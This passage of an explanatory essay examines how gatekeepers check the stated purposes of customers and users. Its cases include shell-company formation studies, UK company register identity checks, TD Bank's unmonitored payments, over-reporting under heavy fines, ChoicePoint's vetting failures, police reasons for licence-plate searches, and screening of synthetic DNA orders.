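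Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms do it. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed, and said they wanted the company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Interviews with people in the industry had shown that these were the most common reasons for forming a shell company. Consulting was also a common cover story among criminals, so the stated purpose suited an honest customer and a dishonest one equally well.

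The researchers then varied the other details at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and advised on government purchasing. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF rules, threatened penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

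The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider demanded a certified copy of an official photo ID. In 48 percent of replies, the provider did not meet the standard for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no documents. The table gives results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

| Version of the email | Offered a company without any documents | Demanded certified documents | Didn't reply |
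|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring b and g, the pass rates for malicious and honest applicants. The low-risk consultant was offered an untraceable company 8.7 percent of the time, and the one who showed clear signs of a corruption risk was offered one 8.9 percent of the time. Among providers that replied, 19 percent offered an anonymous company to the corruption-risk consultant and 16 percent to the low-risk one. An adviser from Uzbekistan isn't necessarily corrupt, but international rules call for extra scrutiny of such a customer, and the providers gave him less. They were more careful about terrorism, though 13 percent of those that replied to the terrorism version still asked for no documents.

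When offered extra money, fewer providers demanded certified documents, but the share willing to do without any documents didn't rise. Telling providers about the FATF rules made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rules was probably not the problem. In the United States, however, mentioning that the tax authority enforces disclosure cut the share of emails that led to a no-documents offer from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Providers there apparently paid more attention to the tax authority because it could take action against them.

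One of the researchers' biggest surprises was that untraceable companies were harder to obtain in tax havens than in rich countries. On average, a customer would have to approach 25 providers in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich countries. No provider in the tax havens of Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas made such an offer, and neither did any in Denmark. Of the 1,722 providers in the separate American sample, only ten asked for certified documents.

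Rich countries probably did worse than poor ones because of differences in regulation and outside pressure. Cost can't explain the gap. Many countries, including the United States, didn't license or regulate these providers, while rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the laws of different places in 2010 with how providers there answered the emails. Providers under stricter laws complied more, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation.

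The emails may make anonymous companies look somewhat easier to get than they were. The researchers stopped before buying anything, so a provider that offered to skip the identity documents could still have asked for a passport before filing the papers. The low reply rate is less of a concern, because when Findley and colleagues later sent the providers that had never answered a harmless email asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90 percent ignored that too.

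When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, 10.0 percent of emails led to an offer that required no documents, up from 8.7 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the second round used a different list of providers. Still, it is hard to see any improvement, even though many countries had tightened their laws during that decade.

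Banks did little better when the researchers approached them as customers. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to ask all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. The banks barely distinguished between them, if at all. The amount of money on offer made no difference either, which is hard to explain if banks were knowingly taking risks for profit. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank staff may simply follow routines. If so, staff who had to ask about purpose as well would record the answer but be no more likely to judge whether it was true.

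### What the British company register confirms

A gatekeeper can also look up a company in an official register, but the entry may contain only what the company itself submitted. In Britain, a law passed in 2015 required companies to name the people who control them, but the registrar, Companies House, long accepted the names without proof. Findley and colleagues mention an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An unverified register can be worse than none if people assume someone has checked it. *Getting Companies House in order*, by the consumer group Which?, reports that 29 percent of the more than 1,400 members it surveyed wrongly believed that Companies House checked directors' identity documents.

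Since 18 November 2025, new directors in the UK have had to verify their identity before a company can be formed. A new company's "persons with significant control" have until 14 days after it is formed. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these are usually people who hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or who can appoint and remove directors. People verify through a government website or an authorised agent. Some of those agents also sell company formation services, and *Global Shell Games* found that British providers were among the most willing to form companies without identity documents.

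Existing companies had up to a year to comply. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reported that 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual statement by 11 November 2026. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) adds that the process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Those corrections are a gain, but a high compliance rate is little evidence of how criminals responded. Most directors are honest and would verify anyway, so the rate could be close to 90 percent even if every fraudster refused.

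The companies that haven't complied are also a mixture. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* counted 33,675 companies with overdue annual statements and at least one director with no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo, which sells company software, argues that many of these directors can't prove who they are. Some may not exist, but others may have ignored the letters or abandoned the business, and the filings don't show which.

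In September 2026, three people became the first to be convicted in cases the Insolvency Service brought under the new rules. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes two directors who had verified late and a third who had let an unverified colleague carry on. All three had proved their identity by the time they came to court, and their fines ranged from £80 to £307. Courts can fine careless directors, but when a director doesn't exist, the registrar has to block the company or strike it off. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that since March 2024 Companies House has removed 145,000 office addresses that it suspected companies were using without consent.

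The new check covers only the first part of what a bank wants to know. Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) describes it as "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are", so it doesn't test whether the named person really controls the company. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* gives the example of Lemixton Solutions, which had Uzbek state contracts worth millions of dollars. The register named a 71-year-old woman from Kent as its only director, shareholder and controller. When reporters asked, her son's company-services firm said that she had been standing in for a client and that neither she nor the firm knew about the contracts. She was a real person, so she could have passed the identity check.

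Such people get just £500 to act as "ghost directors", according to Graham Barrow, a fraud expert quoted in Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*. Tax Policy Associates' *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023) warned two years before the checks began that they wouldn't stop this kind of fraud. The checks do make a false claim of ownership somewhat more expensive, since typing a false name used to cost less than £500. They also make it riskier, because reporters can question a real person, as happened at Lemixton, but not a false name like Mr Christ. Still, £500 is trivial to someone who expects to launder millions.

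The United States took the opposite course. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies were supposed to report their owners to FinCEN for a database open to investigators but not the public. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the duty only for foreign companies that register to do business there. The exemption spares millions of honest small firms from filing a form, but it also means that when an American shell company opens an account, the bank may be the only institution that has asked who owns it. The bank checks the identity of the people the customer names but can generally take the customer's word that they are the owners, so it now knows about as much about ownership as Companies House knew about Lemixton's.

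### What TD Bank didn't monitor

Transaction monitoring is supposed to make up for weak initial checks, because a front company eventually has to move money. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a monitoring programme that appeared "adequate on paper", according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain a proper programme, and agreed to pay about $1.89 billion.

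The bank had chosen not to automatically screen most cheques or domestic electronic transfers, the kind that pay salaries and bills, for suspicious activity. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. It also added no new patterns for the software to look for between 2014 and late 2022, though it introduced new services such as Zelle, which people use to send each other money.

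Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. One deposited over $470 million in cash into accounts held in other people's names. Another, a jewellery business, moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before the bank reported it. The bank should have caught both much sooner by comparing the accounts' activity with what it expected, whatever the customers had said when they opened them. The third deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, with the help of five bank employees who issued dozens of cards.

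Besides the failures in its software, the bank let some customers continue after noticing that something was wrong. Employees joked or complained in internal messages that the bank was "convenient" for criminals, and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. The bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. More than $5 billion passed through accounts that it had already decided to close.

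Senior executives had ordered that the budget stay flat while profits and risks grew. Their reasoning resembles that of the liar in Becker's calculation, who weighs a certain gain against an uncertain penalty. Limiting monitoring saves money every day, while any fine would come years later. A written customer-check policy also protects a bank for a while, because an examiner who reads it will find all four parts. An outsider would have needed to ask what share of payments the software monitored, and the same question is worth asking of any gatekeeper that relies on post-approval monitoring.

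### When fear of fines produces too many reports

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how bigger fines, the obvious remedy after a case like TD Bank, can backfire. American banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000 and, since 1996, any activity they consider suspicious. The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't learn exactly how to avoid a report. Takáts's model concerns the reports of suspicious activity.

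In the model, a bank handles a transaction that may or may not be money laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it gets a warning or an all-clear, either of which may be wrong. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether a report exists, because the bank can't convey everything it knows about the customer in a short form. The government investigates, and if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

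Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the probability that the sign is correct. After a warning sign, the probability of laundering is

β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

and after an all-clear it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Suppose that 1 percent of transactions are laundering and that the bank's warning sign is right 90 percent of the time. Among 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and the bank gets warnings for 90 of these and for 990 innocent ones. The probability that a transaction is laundering is therefore about 8.3 percent if there is a warning (β₁) and about 0.11 percent if there isn't (β₀). If the bank reports only transactions with warnings, investigators who look into 100 reports will find about eight cases of laundering. If it reports every transaction, they will find about one, as they would by picking transactions at random.

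The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Suppose that a report costs the bank $50 and that the government would uncover one in ten cases of unreported laundering. The bank gains by reporting a transaction when

β × 0.1 × fine > $50

For a transaction with a warning sign, this holds once the fine exceeds $6,000. For one with an all-clear, it holds once the fine exceeds about $446,000. Between those two amounts the reports are useful. Above the higher one, a bank that cares only about its own costs reports everyone, and its reports contain no information. (These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring. It also treats the government's effort as fixed, whereas in the full model the government adjusts it.)

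A report then becomes less informative, as a stated purpose does when every patient reports pain. In his work on punishment, Becker favoured severe penalties for offenders, but Takáts points out that the bank is an informant, not the criminal, so higher fines only change what it tells the government. He recommends lower fines and a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing useless ones.

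He also concludes, less intuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harmful crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report one is more likely to be found out. The bank's fear of a fine depends on how large and how likely the fine is, so a likelier fine has to be smaller to keep the bank from reporting everyone.

The evidence for the model is suggestive but not conclusive. Takáts notes that fines and reports in the United States had both risen over the previous ten years, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Regulators had begun to complain of "defensive filing". In one well-known mistake, a report named Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. But prosecutions could also have fallen because investigators had turned to other work, such as terrorism cases.

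*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-laundering authority to compare banks before and after inspections. Here, by contrast, inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authority followed up with some kind of action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This result is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that a bank under too little pressure will report too little. The Italian banks may have been under too little pressure. Inspections also differ from fines for missed cases, because an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions.

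The TD Bank case shows that a system can have both problems at once. A bank can save money by leaving most payments unmonitored and still report every doubtful payment it notices. Fines for missed launderers are meant to encourage both monitoring and reporting, but reporting is a much cheaper way for a bank to protect itself. A regulator who counted reports could mistake frequent reporting for thorough monitoring.

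### Money stopped and crime deterred

Critics of the whole system usually begin with how little money it catches. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. Even David Lewis, then the head of staff at FATF, which sets the rules, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate", as quoted by Findley, Gullo and colleagues.

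The system is also expensive. *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, published by the free-market foundation ECAEF, cites an estimate that banks worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance in 2022. Laundering is usually guessed to be 2 to 5 percent of world output. Seizing 0.2 percent of that would bring in roughly $4 billion to $10 billion a year, a small fraction of the compliance cost. These numbers are all rough, but they would have to be off by a factor of more than 20 for the seizures to cover the cost.

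A counterargument is that seizures are the wrong measure, because customer checks may discourage some crimes, push criminals towards slower and riskier ways of moving money, and leave records that later help detectives solve a case. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5 to 15 percent of the sum they handle. At those rates, a drug dealer would pay $50,000 to $150,000 to make $1 million usable, which would make the crime less profitable. Criminals would pay part of that fee even without bank checks, because they would still need to hide the money from the police.

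The TD Bank case suggests that weak checks can do little to deter launderers. The network that deposited $470 million in cash gave bank employees about $57,000 in gift cards, roughly 0.01% of that sum, to keep processing its transactions. The launderers had other expenses, but getting past the bank seems to have been among the smallest.

Nobody has directly measured how much the checks deter crime. That would require comparing crime in places that introduced strict checks with crime in similar places that didn't, much as economists compared American states with and without mandatory prescription databases. Few such comparisons are possible because nearly every country adopted roughly the same rules. The low seizure rate is therefore good evidence that checks rarely catch criminals' money, but much weaker evidence that they don't prevent crime.

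### Customers who cost too much to check

Checks also harm customers who tell the truth. Suppose a small charity sends money to Yemen for food. The bank earns $400 a year from the account, but reviewing its payments costs $900. The bank would lose money even if it were certain the charity was honest, so it closes the account. Bankers call this de-risking. In 2013, Barclays told many money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, through which Somalis abroad sent money to relatives at home.

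When a bank drops a whole group of customers, such as charities, it doesn't judge anyone's stated purpose. The honest customers lose their accounts along with the dishonest ones, whom they usually far outnumber. More evidence from a charity might not help, because the bank has to pay someone to read it.

*Global Shell Games* shows a small sign of the same effect. Providers left 58 percent of the emails in the terrorism version unanswered, compared with 45 percent in the low-risk version. Findley and colleagues treat the lower response rate as a possible form of caution, and it did make anonymous companies harder to get. But a real Lebanese consultant who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia would have written much the same email and been just as likely to get no reply, and so no chance to show a passport.

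Banks have little reason to avoid this mistake. They can be fined enormous sums for keeping a launderer, but normally face no penalty for turning away an honest customer. Takáts's proposed fee for useless reports would make banks pay for false alarms, but it wouldn't apply to a bank that closed the account instead of reporting it. The fee could even encourage closures, since a bank has nothing to report once the customer is gone.

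Some customers who lose their accounts turn to informal networks such as hawala, in which a broker in one country takes the cash and a partner in another pays it out. These networks usually leave no proper records. The charity's food money may still reach Yemen, but no bank will compare the payments with what the charity said it would do.

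## Purposes declared to search personal data

A company that sells someone's credit history rarely sees what the buyer does with it, whereas a bank can watch an account for years. US law therefore requires the buyer to declare a purpose first. Police officers who search networks of licence-plate cameras must also give a reason, often only a word or two. Some people have got past both requirements with false or empty declarations. But the police system logs every search, and outsiders have used released logs to see what reasons officers give.

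### How impostors became ChoicePoint customers

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company may supply a consumer report, such as a credit history, only for purposes listed in the law. The buyer certifies the purpose, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify the buyer's identity and the certified use. The company must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer will use the report for something else.

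ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold these reports and other personal records to more than 50,000 businesses, including insurers, landlords, debt collectors and private investigators. Some of its customers were fraudsters who had applied as businesses with false credentials. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, investigated how they had gained access. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) lists the warning signs that ChoicePoint allegedly accepted without further inquiry.

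| Part of the application | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Address | An apartment or a commercial mailbox, or different addresses on tax and utility papers |
| Telephone | Only a mobile number, or a bill at the residential rate |
| Registration | Company papers that listed the business as suspended, or a tax registration cancelled days earlier |
| Form | No business licence number, or even no last name for the applicant |
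| Delivery | Faxes from public commercial premises, with several supposedly separate businesses using the same number |

ChoicePoint's business included helping other companies verify identities and credentials. Yet it approved applicants whom its internal reports linked to possible fraud with another person's Social Security number.

ChoicePoint could have caught these people without judging their intentions, because nearly all the signs concerned whether their businesses existed. A visit to the address would have revealed many of those signs.

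Other signs appeared only after approval. One customer claimed to lease apartments, but in a short time it bought far more reports than the number of units it had claimed. The excess was a good reason to ask for the tenants' applications, though it didn't prove fraud, since a landlord may screen several applicants for one apartment. Another customer had a disconnected telephone, a wrong address and a credit card in a stranger's name, and paid with money orders from several issuers. Police had been sending ChoicePoint subpoenas about fraudulent accounts since 2001, but according to the FTC, the company didn't tighten its approvals or monitor its customers.

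In February 2005, as California law required, ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it might have disclosed their data to people with no lawful purpose. It later notified another 128,000 people, most or all of them in other states, bringing the total to 163,000. Fraudsters had obtained nearly 10,000 credit reports, and at least 800 cases of identity theft followed. ChoicePoint had been telling the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process".

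The complaint also describes a harder problem that better vetting wouldn't solve. Lawyers, private investigators and insurers typically have both lawful and unlawful uses for credit reports. An investigator with a genuine licence could check a debtor for a client, then check a former spouse without a lawful reason. The FTC faulted ChoicePoint for not using site visits or audits to make sure such customers stuck to lawful uses.

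### The 2006 order and a monitoring tool left off

ChoicePoint settled in January 2006 without admitting a violation. It agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million for consumers. The court order required it to verify the identity of businesses that applied for reports, visit some of their premises and audit how customers used the reports. An independent professional also had to assess its data security every two years until 2026.

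For licensed investigators, the most important change was the audits of how customers used the reports. An auditor can pick one report and ask which client or tenant it was for, and the customer must produce a matching record. The order required ChoicePoint to check at least some certificates against what customers did, whereas previously a certificate had only given them access to the data.

But monitoring can lapse after a reform. The FTC reported that ChoicePoint turned off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases in April 2008 and didn't notice for four months. During that time, an unknown person searched the database for 30 days, exposing the personal information of 13,750 people. The FTC thought ChoicePoint would probably have detected the searches much earlier if the tool had been on. ChoicePoint reported the breach to the FTC itself and blamed human error, according to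 Internet News' *FTC Reprimands ChoicePoint for Latest Data Breach Incident*. TD Bank, by contrast, had chosen to leave most of its payments unmonitored.

An assessment every two years can easily miss a four-month lapse. The lapse is also hard to notice from inside the company, because a broken alarm and a quiet month both produce no alerts. A company can tell which it is by regularly running a suspicious search of its own and checking that the alarm goes off. The 2009 settlement took the simpler course of requiring ChoicePoint to send the FTC details every two months, for two years, of how it was protecting the database. ChoicePoint also paid $275,000.

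### What officers type before a licence-plate search

Flock Safety runs the best-known network of licence-plate cameras. The cameras photograph every passing car, and Flock stores the plate with the time and place. By August 2026 the network had about 120,000 cameras, and more than 7,000 organisations had contracts with the company, according to The Record. A police officer can enter a plate number and see where the car has been, often across thousands of other agencies' networks. The officer doesn't need a warrant but must give a reason.

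For years officers typed the reason for a search into an open text field, which accepted almost anything. Range Media found searches of cameras in Spokane County, Washington, with "." or "1" as the reason. An officer in Mississippi made 11 searches for a "bad guy" and entered "NA" for the case number.

The largest analyses come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the cameras. It used public records requests to get logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. For about 20 percent of the searches, agencies gave only a vague reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". In another set of 11.4 million searches, the reason for more than 14 percent (about 1.6 million) was just the word "investigation", according to an essay by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

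Some officers gave no real reason for their searches. Alajaji and Maass (2026), in *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, describe an officer in Goshen who searched data from 82,413 cameras and typed "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason. Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) also reports "hehe", "asdfg" and "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". More than 30 agencies entered "TBD" in over 6,300 searches. These entries got most of the attention but are rare. Even if all the "TBD" searches were among the 12 million searches in EFF's ten-month dataset, they would make up about one in 2,000. The vague entries matter much more, because there are millions of them and they look normal.

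### What a short reason shows

A short reason doesn't show that a search was improper. A detective who types "investigation" may be looking for a murderer. Nobody can tell even from "LMAO" why the officer wanted the plate. When EFF asked police departments about the joke entries, some said they had counselled the officers and others said they would review the searches.

Officers can also have a good reason to write little in the reason field. Flock Safety says the field often contains sensitive details of active investigations, and it now lets agencies omit the field from the search records they publish. So no one can tell from the log alone whether a vague entry came from an officer who was careful, lazy or hiding something.

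It can still reveal a pattern. Bob Sklar, who often criticises the local government in North Manchester, Indiana, found 63 searches for his licence plate between December 2024 and the end of 2025. The reasons included "Locate", "PATROL" and his own surname. Some of the searches went back 30 days, and he says an officer once asked him how his trip to Philadelphia had been. According to WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands*, nobody has charged Sklar with a crime.

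The agencies said their searches were legitimate. The county sheriff's office said its searches were meant "to ensure officer safety during traffic stops". That could explain checking a plate at the roadside, but hardly searching a month of someone's movements. However, the report doesn't say which agency ran the 30-day searches. The searches appear to be legal anyway, because Indiana has no state law on the cameras. An auditor would learn far more from the number of searches and their date ranges than from the word "Locate".

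### Improper purposes that officers wrote down

The logs have been most useful when officers openly stated a questionable purpose. An officer in Texas wrote "had an abortion, search for female". Other entries mentioned immigration, including some in Illinois, where state law prohibits police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement. Reason magazine quotes the mayor of Danville, Illinois, denying that the records showed local police searching on behalf of the federal immigration service. A police chief said he didn't know what one search was for, although the logged reason was "immigration violation".

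EFF found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests. In most cases the officers named no crime, and they often gave only "protest" as the reason. EFF accepts that some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, and a few were meant to protect the protesters. A police officer in Wichita, for example, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests. Searches that used stereotyped terms for Romani people are harder to defend. More than 80 agencies ran them, in many cases without mentioning a suspected crime, according to EFF research republished by Techdirt. Another EFF review of the logs found that some agencies used the network for milder purposes that few drivers would expect, such as checking where people lived or vetting job applicants.

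Each officer seems to have entered the real purpose, so none of these entries was a pretext. An officer who wanted to track a protester or a former partner could have typed "stolen vehicle" and left nothing for a journalist to find. The ACLU essay argues that officers will learn to do this from the publicity. Local police and federal agents on one task force were already discussing it in text messages. One of them had lost access to Flock and blamed someone who had drawn attention by entering "immigration" as the reason while using another officer's account. The messages also suggest that people shared accounts, so the person named in the log may not be the one who searched.

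If officers learn to avoid words that reveal a bad purpose, the log will contain fewer bad reasons even if the searches don't change, a form of drift that would look like progress. After the Texas case, Flock audited its searches and announced that it had found no credible case of police using the system to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU points out that such an audit can find only cases where an officer wrote down that purpose.

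### Menus, filters and missing names

Flock began changing the system in December 2025. Its email to customers, published by the website Have I Been Flocked (2025), announced a required "Offense Type" field with choices based on the national crime-reporting codes. The field prevents entries like "asdfg" and makes searches easier to count, but it also gives an officer with no proper reason a list of acceptable ones. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that many officers select "other".

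The same email announced that agencies would see less about searches that other agencies ran on their cameras. The shared logs no longer show the officer's name, the plate or any typed reason, though they still show the searching agency, the date, the offence type and an identifying number for each search. Flock says that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers and publish their contact details, and that nearly 200 police leaders had complained. That risk is serious, but the change also means that Sklar could no longer trace the searches in his case the way he did. His case came to light through shared logs from other states, after his own town refused to say who had placed an alert on his car.

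States and members of Congress have also tried to rule out particular purposes. To comply with Illinois law, Flock built a filter that blocks searches of the state's cameras if the entry contains forbidden terms. Officers can avoid such a filter by leaving those terms out. Senator Ron Wyden negotiated a similar filter for Oregon in 2025 but called the agreement "meaningless" a few months later because officers could easily get round it.

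In August 2026, after a series of officer arrests and resignations over alleged misuse, Flock made audit tools and search justifications mandatory for all police customers, according to WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*. Fortune (2026) reported that cities can now choose the offences for which outside agencies may search their cameras, and that the software automatically flags emergency overrides for review. The Record noted that it was unclear what would stop an officer from lying about the offence.

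Flock also recommends that agencies keep data for seven days instead of its earlier default of 30. This limits the damage even if no one checks whether an officer's stated purpose is true, because an officer who lies gets a week of someone's movements instead of a month. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls the shorter period the most consequential of the reforms, though agencies can still choose a longer one.

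Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he had hoped that state and local lawmakers would require the company's optional safeguards, but that they hadn't. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the law should require such safeguards so that the public doesn't depend on one company. Washington, Oregon, Kentucky and Connecticut did pass laws between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that require some kind of auditing.

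### Comparing the reason with the search

The August changes also required a case number, which could do more than the menu to expose a false reason. Suppose an officer looks up a former partner's car and selects "stolen vehicle". If the choice only unlocks the search, the lie is enough to get the results. If the log also holds the plate and a case number, an auditor can open the case file and see whether anyone reported that car stolen. Even if the officer invents a number or borrows one from a real theft, the plate won't match.

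That works only if someone opens the file. The ACLU warns that officers can easily fake case numbers, and that the public can't realistically request a file for every search. The agency that owns the cameras can't make the comparison either, because its log no longer includes the plate. Only the officer's department holds the whole record, so the check depends on how willing police managers are to investigate their staff. An outside auditor with confidential access could do the same work without exposing undercover officers.

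Some departments do check for misuse. A team of television reporters, whose findings WDRB published, counted more than 70 cases in which police staff were investigated, disciplined or arrested over their use of Flock. Many had allegedly looked up partners or relatives. Internal audits uncovered most of the cases, and Flock points out that its own records provided evidence in several. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) describes a broader list of more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, kept by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. That list includes wrongful stops as well as stalking. Neither count shows what share of offenders the audits catch.

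Software can help by looking for odd behaviour, whatever the stated reason. Flock Safety says its Audit Assistance tool, introduced in spring 2026, flags abnormal activity for a department's administrators. A police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, which tested the tool early, told Police Magazine that it makes every search accountable. The tool should be good at spotting an officer who keeps searching for the same plate, even if the officer selects a different offence each time.

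Random checks are also better at detecting repeated misuse. In a hypothetical audit that compares one search in 50 with its case file, an officer who makes 50 improper searches has a 64 percent chance of having at least one examined, compared with 2 percent for an officer who makes only one. If a stalker needs to find someone only once, the audit will probably come too late or not at all.

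## Customer screening for synthetic DNA

Scientists order synthetic DNA from companies to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial products, and some of this work needs genes from dangerous pathogens. A malicious customer could want the same genes to build a pathogen, and would need to succeed only once. Responsible suppliers therefore check both the sequence and the customer, and ask about purpose when the sequence is worrying.

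### What happens to a flagged order

Suppose a scientist at a small vaccine company orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier verifies the scientist's identity, as it should for every customer, and software compares the sequence with those of regulated pathogens. The software finds a match and flags the order as containing a "sequence of concern". The supplier then asks about the scientist's institution and intended use, and a reviewer decides whether to ship the DNA, refuse the order or ask for more documents. A customer who orders a harmless gene rarely has to explain anything.

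Five major suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and wrote a common screening protocol. A company must demonstrate its screening to join, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium doesn't require further tests. Under an earlier version of the protocol, members supplied genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research", according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*.

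Newer rules define in more detail what counts as a demonstration. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares the consortium's current protocol with the US framework and the UK guidance, all from 2024. In the table, "partly" means a document implies the requirement or includes some of it.

| Evidence for a flagged order | Consortium | US | UK | What rests on the customer's word |
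|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | All of it |
| Affiliation with a genuine institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | The tie to the institution, until the supplier confirms it |
| Publications or other research history | Partly | Yes | Yes | That the new order continues the same work |
| Approval from a biosafety officer or similar | Partly | Yes | Partly | The officer's contact details, until the supplier checks them |
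| A delivery address that fits the institution | Partly | Partly | Partly | Who will use the DNA after delivery |

Only the question in the first row is directly about purpose, and customers often answer it with just "research purposes". A longer answer may not help the reviewer much. At a workshop run by IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that supports DNA screening, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several organisms. He came away with new respect for professional reviewers, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about legitimate uses of another.

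### A biosafety officer's signature

IBBIS has written order forms that rely less on the customer's description of the planned use. A biosafety officer, who oversees risky laboratory work at an institution, can sign the form to confirm that the institution has approved the project. The supplier then doesn't have to judge the use.

This is better evidence of purpose than most gatekeepers get. The officer may have reviewed the project before anyone ordered DNA, can visit the laboratory, and will still be at the institution when the DNA arrives. Unlike a doctor who certifies cannabis patients, the officer doesn't earn a fee for each approval, although the institution has an interest in letting its research go ahead.

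An approval covers a project, however, and Carter and colleagues point out that even a detailed approval doesn't list everyone who might contribute or every sequence they might need. A dishonest member of an approved team could order a sequence the project doesn't require. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the institution behind it, since a secret weapons programme such as Biopreparat could have approved its own scientists' orders.

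Many honest scientists can't get such a signature. An early draft of the IBBIS form required one from any established life-science institution, until IBBIS learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The current form lets these laboratories provide at least two other signs of legitimacy instead, such as legal registration, biosafety training or official certification. These help the scientist at the small vaccine company by establishing that the company is genuine, but they give little evidence of why it needs this gene. Checking email addresses can also mislead. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that researchers at well-known universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal ones.

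Resellers make confirmation even harder. A company that orders DNA for its own customers may be the only one that knows who will use it, so the newer rules ask resellers to attest that they have checked. Carter and colleagues consider this the least developed part of customer screening, and the original supplier would have the most trouble noticing diversion here.

### The cost and accuracy of checking customers

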